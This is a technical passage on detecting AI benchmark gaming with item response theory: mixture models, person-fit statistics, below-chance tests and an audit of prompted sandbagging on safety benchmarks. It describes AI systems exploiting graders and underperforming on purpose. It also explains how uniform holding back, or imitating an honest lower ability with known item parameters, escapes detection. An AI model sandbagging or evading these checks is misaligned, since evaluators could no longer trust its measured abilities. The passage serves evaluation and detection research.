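Counting exploits as failures assumes that the system couldn't have solved the tasks honestly, which is false for at least one model in Jain's data. Discarding the exploited runs is safe only if the system is equally likely to cheat whether or not it would otherwise have passed. If it cheats mainly when stuck, most of the discarded runs would have been failures, and the estimate is too high. Rerunning the task with the exploit closed avoids both assumptions.

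### Group terms and mixture models

When a rerun is impossible, an analyst can add gaming to the item response model. One option is to give a suspect group its own shift γ(y) at each threshold:

P(Y > y) = F(α(θ − δ(y) − γ(y))).

In the five-grade example, the shifts would be −0.27, −0.34, −0.51 and −0.86 for respondents with ability 0.5. *DIF Statistical Inference without Knowing Anchoring Items* (2021) gives similar terms for the partial credit model, one for each combination of item and category. Its method avoids the need for known anchors by assuming that the true shifts have the smallest possible total size.

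Real questionnaires show such uneven shifts. *Item-Focussed Trees for the Detection of Differential Item Functioning* (2016) found a personality item whose first and fourth thresholds were somewhat higher for women than for men. But for another item, only 2 of the 133 people in one group had chosen the top category. An evaluation of a couple of dozen AI systems would often have even less data on the top threshold, where an exploit has its largest effect.

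Threshold-specific terms also describe the exploit only approximately. The shifts for a system with ability 2.5 are −0.23 to −0.34, so terms estimated from a group of mixed ability would be too small for its weakest members and too large for its strongest. The mixture formula uses one number, π, for all four thresholds and fits every ability, provided that exploits always earn the top grade and are equally common at every ability. It is the better choice when the analyst knows how the exploit works, while threshold-specific terms are more useful for discovering that something odd is happening at the top of the scale.

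An analyst can use either approach without knowing in advance which systems cheat, because group membership can be estimated too. In a mixture model, each respondent belongs to a hidden class, such as "exposed" or "not exposed", and the model calculates the probability of each class from the respondent's scores. Wallin and Huang cite a 2022 model that sorts both items and respondents into hidden classes to find leaked questions and the people who had seen them.

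*A Regularised Latent-Class Item Response Model for Detecting Measurement Non-Invariance* (Wallin and Huang, 2026) extends this approach to graded items. Each class can have its own location and discrimination for an item, but the classes share the spacing of the thresholds. At any given ability, a change of class therefore shifts all thresholds by the same amount. That suits a partly memorised item but can't describe the exploit, which would require the class to have a π or a separate γ(y) for each threshold.

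Fitting a model with hidden classes can produce different classes from different starting points, and small classes provide little information about their item parameters. A statistically distinct class might also be a model family with unusual training rather than a group of models that cheated. Like the median rule for Rasch items, this method fails when most of a benchmark has leaked. For AI agents, reading the transcripts is usually a better way to find exploits than inferring them from scores, because transcripts can show what a particular run did.

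### Why holding back looks like lower ability

If a system holds back evenly, its effective ability is θ − s on every item and at every threshold. A system with ability 1.5 that hides one unit produces the same distribution of scores as an honest system with ability 0.5, whether the items are pass/fail, graded or continuous. A uniformly stricter judge would have the same effect. No statistic calculated from these scores alone can detect the behaviour, however fine the scores are.

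Cruder strategies leave a detectable pattern in the scores. If the respondent with ability 0.5 deliberately scores zero in 20% of runs, its log-odds of passing the four thresholds fall by 0.86, 0.51, 0.34 and 0.27. These are the exploit's four numbers in reverse order, with the largest change now at the lowest threshold. Crashes in the agent's software would produce the same pattern, though, so an excess of zeros needs further investigation.

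A system that knows none of the answers to a 100-question multiple-choice test with four options per question gets about 25 right by guessing, and has only about a 4% chance of getting 17 or fewer. A score well below chance suggests that the system knows the answers and is avoiding them. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) took this test from neuropsychology, where doctors use it to identify patients who feign memory loss. When told to underperform, however, the small language models it studied favoured certain answer positions rather than avoiding the correct answers.

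*Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) reports that Llama-3-8B spread its answers almost evenly over the options under honest conditions. When told to underperform, it chose option E 31.8% of the time and option F 26.1%. Records of the chosen options can therefore reveal signs of deliberate underperformance that right-or-wrong scores hide, but a more capable system could imitate an honest spread.

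### Person-fit statistics for graded scores

Selective underperformance is easier to detect. A system that fails easy items on one topic while passing hard items on others has an improbable pattern of scores. Person-fit statistics measure how improbable it is. The most common one, l_z, starts with the log-likelihood of the respondent's scores at its estimated ability,

ℓ = Σ log P(yᵢ | θ̂),

and standardises it:

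l_z = (ℓ − expected ℓ) / (standard deviation of ℓ).

A strongly negative value means that the pattern is less probable than the model expects.

For graded items, P(yᵢ | θ̂) is the probability of the observed grade. The expected log-likelihood of one item is Σ p_r log p_r, where r runs over the grades, and its variance is

Σ p_r (log p_r)² − (Σ p_r log p_r)².

Under local independence, both are sums over items. Suppose an easy item has difficulties −3, −2, −1 and 0 and a hard one has 1, 2, 3 and 4. One respondent scores 4 on the easy item and 0 on the hard one, and another does the reverse. Both respondents have an estimated ability of 0.5, but the first pattern has a probability of 0.39 and an l_z of 0.99, while the second has a probability of 0.0009 and an l_z of −3.87.

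The log-density of a continuous score includes log δ′(y), which depends on the score's units. In the thresholds model, x = α(θ − δ(Y)) has density f for every item and respondent, so one can sum log f(x) instead, which leaves out the slope δ′. For an evaluation with mixed formats, one can add these terms to the log-probabilities of the pass/fail and graded scores and standardise the total by simulation.

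Simulation is also advisable because the common practice of comparing l_z with a standard normal distribution is wrong when the ability is estimated from the same scores, as the psychometrician Tom Snijders showed in 2001. *Simplicity Above Elegance* (2026) derives his correction more simply, again only for pass/fail items. For graded items, an evaluator can simulate honest scores at the estimated ability, re-estimate the ability each time and see how l_z varies.

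With the five-grade item and exploits in 20% of runs, an 80% chance of detection at a 5% false-positive rate takes about 290 scores if the cut-off for l_z comes from simulation, and about 1,100 with the standard normal cut-off. Even with the simulated cut-off, l_z is less efficient than comparing the frequencies of the grades, which took about 200 scores, because l_z responds to improbable scores of any kind and a top grade on this item is not very improbable.

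Infit, another person-fit statistic, divides the sum of squared differences between observed and expected scores by the sum of their variances. *Rasch Analysis of the Mathematics Self Concept Questionnaire* (2018) notes that the same calculation works for pass/fail and graded items. The value should be close to 1. Values far above 1 indicate erratic scores, and values far below 1 indicate scores more regular than the model predicts.

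Fixed cut-offs for infit can be misleading on short scales. *Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* (2026) compared answers from people and language models on two seven-item rating scales, one about using computers and one about using mobile devices. Infit was below 0.70 for 38% of people and 43% of language-model records on the computer scale, and for 37% and 53% on the mobile-device scale. Because this cut-off flags more than a third of people, it does little to show whether an AI system is behaving strangely.

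### An audit of eight safety benchmarks

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, from August 2026, tested person-fit on AI systems as part of a larger study. It used answers from up to 192 language models to eight safety benchmarks with 5,255 items. Some benchmarks reward refusing harmful requests, one rewards answering requests that only look harmful, and others test truthfulness or how models handle requests whose harm depends on context.

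The paper fitted a two-parameter logistic model to each benchmark, then analysed the correlations between the resulting ability estimates for the 134 models with complete scores. One common factor explained 47% of the variance, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. The paper calls the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Not all statistical criteria supported three factors, so it is safer to conclude that there are at least two.

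A single safety score would be misleading. Models' abilities on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which reward refusals, correlated at 0.89. Both correlated at around −0.7 with ability on OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests. If the three were averaged, the points a cautious model gained for refusing harmful requests would be offset by those it lost for refusing harmless ones.

Discriminations were unstable, as in the multilingual study. The paper split the models into two halves, selected the 25 items with the highest discriminations in one half and re-estimated their discriminations in the other. On average, the items kept only 28% of their discrimination on AdvBench and 38% on HarmBench. With priors, they kept 68% and 76%, so chance still inflated the first estimates a good deal. Likelihood ratio tests rejected equal discriminations on all eight benchmarks, but the Rasch model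 had the better BIC, which penalises extra parameters heavily, on seven.

Adaptive selection helped most in very short tests. With ten items, it estimated the full scores on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard with 18–34% less error than random selection. The advantage fell to 4–21% with 25 items. With 50 items, random selection was at least as good on five of the eight benchmarks.

In the audits, models were told in a system prompt that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. This instruction applied to every item (uniform), to the model's weakest category of harm (targeted) or only when a trigger phrase appeared (triggered). It concealed the models' willingness to answer harmful requests. HarmBench counts a refusal as a pass, so the concealment raised their estimated ability, whereas hiding a skill would lower it. The statistical problem is the same in both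 cases.

The paper flagged a run if its l_z was below −0.87, a value that 10% of 171 genuine models fell below. The 10% cut-off for a standard normal distribution is −1.28, so setting it from genuine models made a practical difference. The table gives the number of runs flagged under each of three prompt wordings.

| Scope | Plain | Persona | Incentive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted | 10 of 11 | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 90% |
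| Triggered | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 97% |
| Uniform | 2 of 11 | 2 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 35% |

The person-fit test flagged 80–100% of selective cases under every wording but missed most uniform ones, as the argument about s predicts. Uniform caution moved the estimated ability by a median of 1.69, compared with 0.24 to 0.35 for the selective kinds. A second test therefore compares the ability estimated from 40 items with an earlier estimate for the same model. It flagged 84% of uniform cases, and the two tests together detected 94–97% of cases in every scope.

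These rates come from only 10 or 11 runs per condition, and even ten detections out of ten are compatible with a true rate of 74%. The false-positive rate also matters more when few systems cheat. If one system in twenty underperforms selectively, and person-fit catches 90% of those but also flags 10% of the other systems, only about a third of the systems it flags are underperforming selectively. Using both tests can only add to these false alarms.

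The comparison with past ability works only if the earlier estimate was accurate. A change in ability may also have an innocent cause, such as an update to the model. In a separate check of individual answers, the paper found that one model's TruthfulQA responses had changed on 33.6% of items in two months, when about 2% would have been normal.

The study used only binary scores, so it did not test whether graded scores would improve detection. They probably would for systems that sometimes give worthless answers on purpose, but not for systems that hold back evenly. The study also used models following an instruction in a prompt, and the paper warns that models trained to evade detection may be harder to catch. A system with access to the item parameters could choose an ability below its own and pass each item with the probability expected at that ability. Its l_z would then have the same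 distribution as that of an honest system of that ability.
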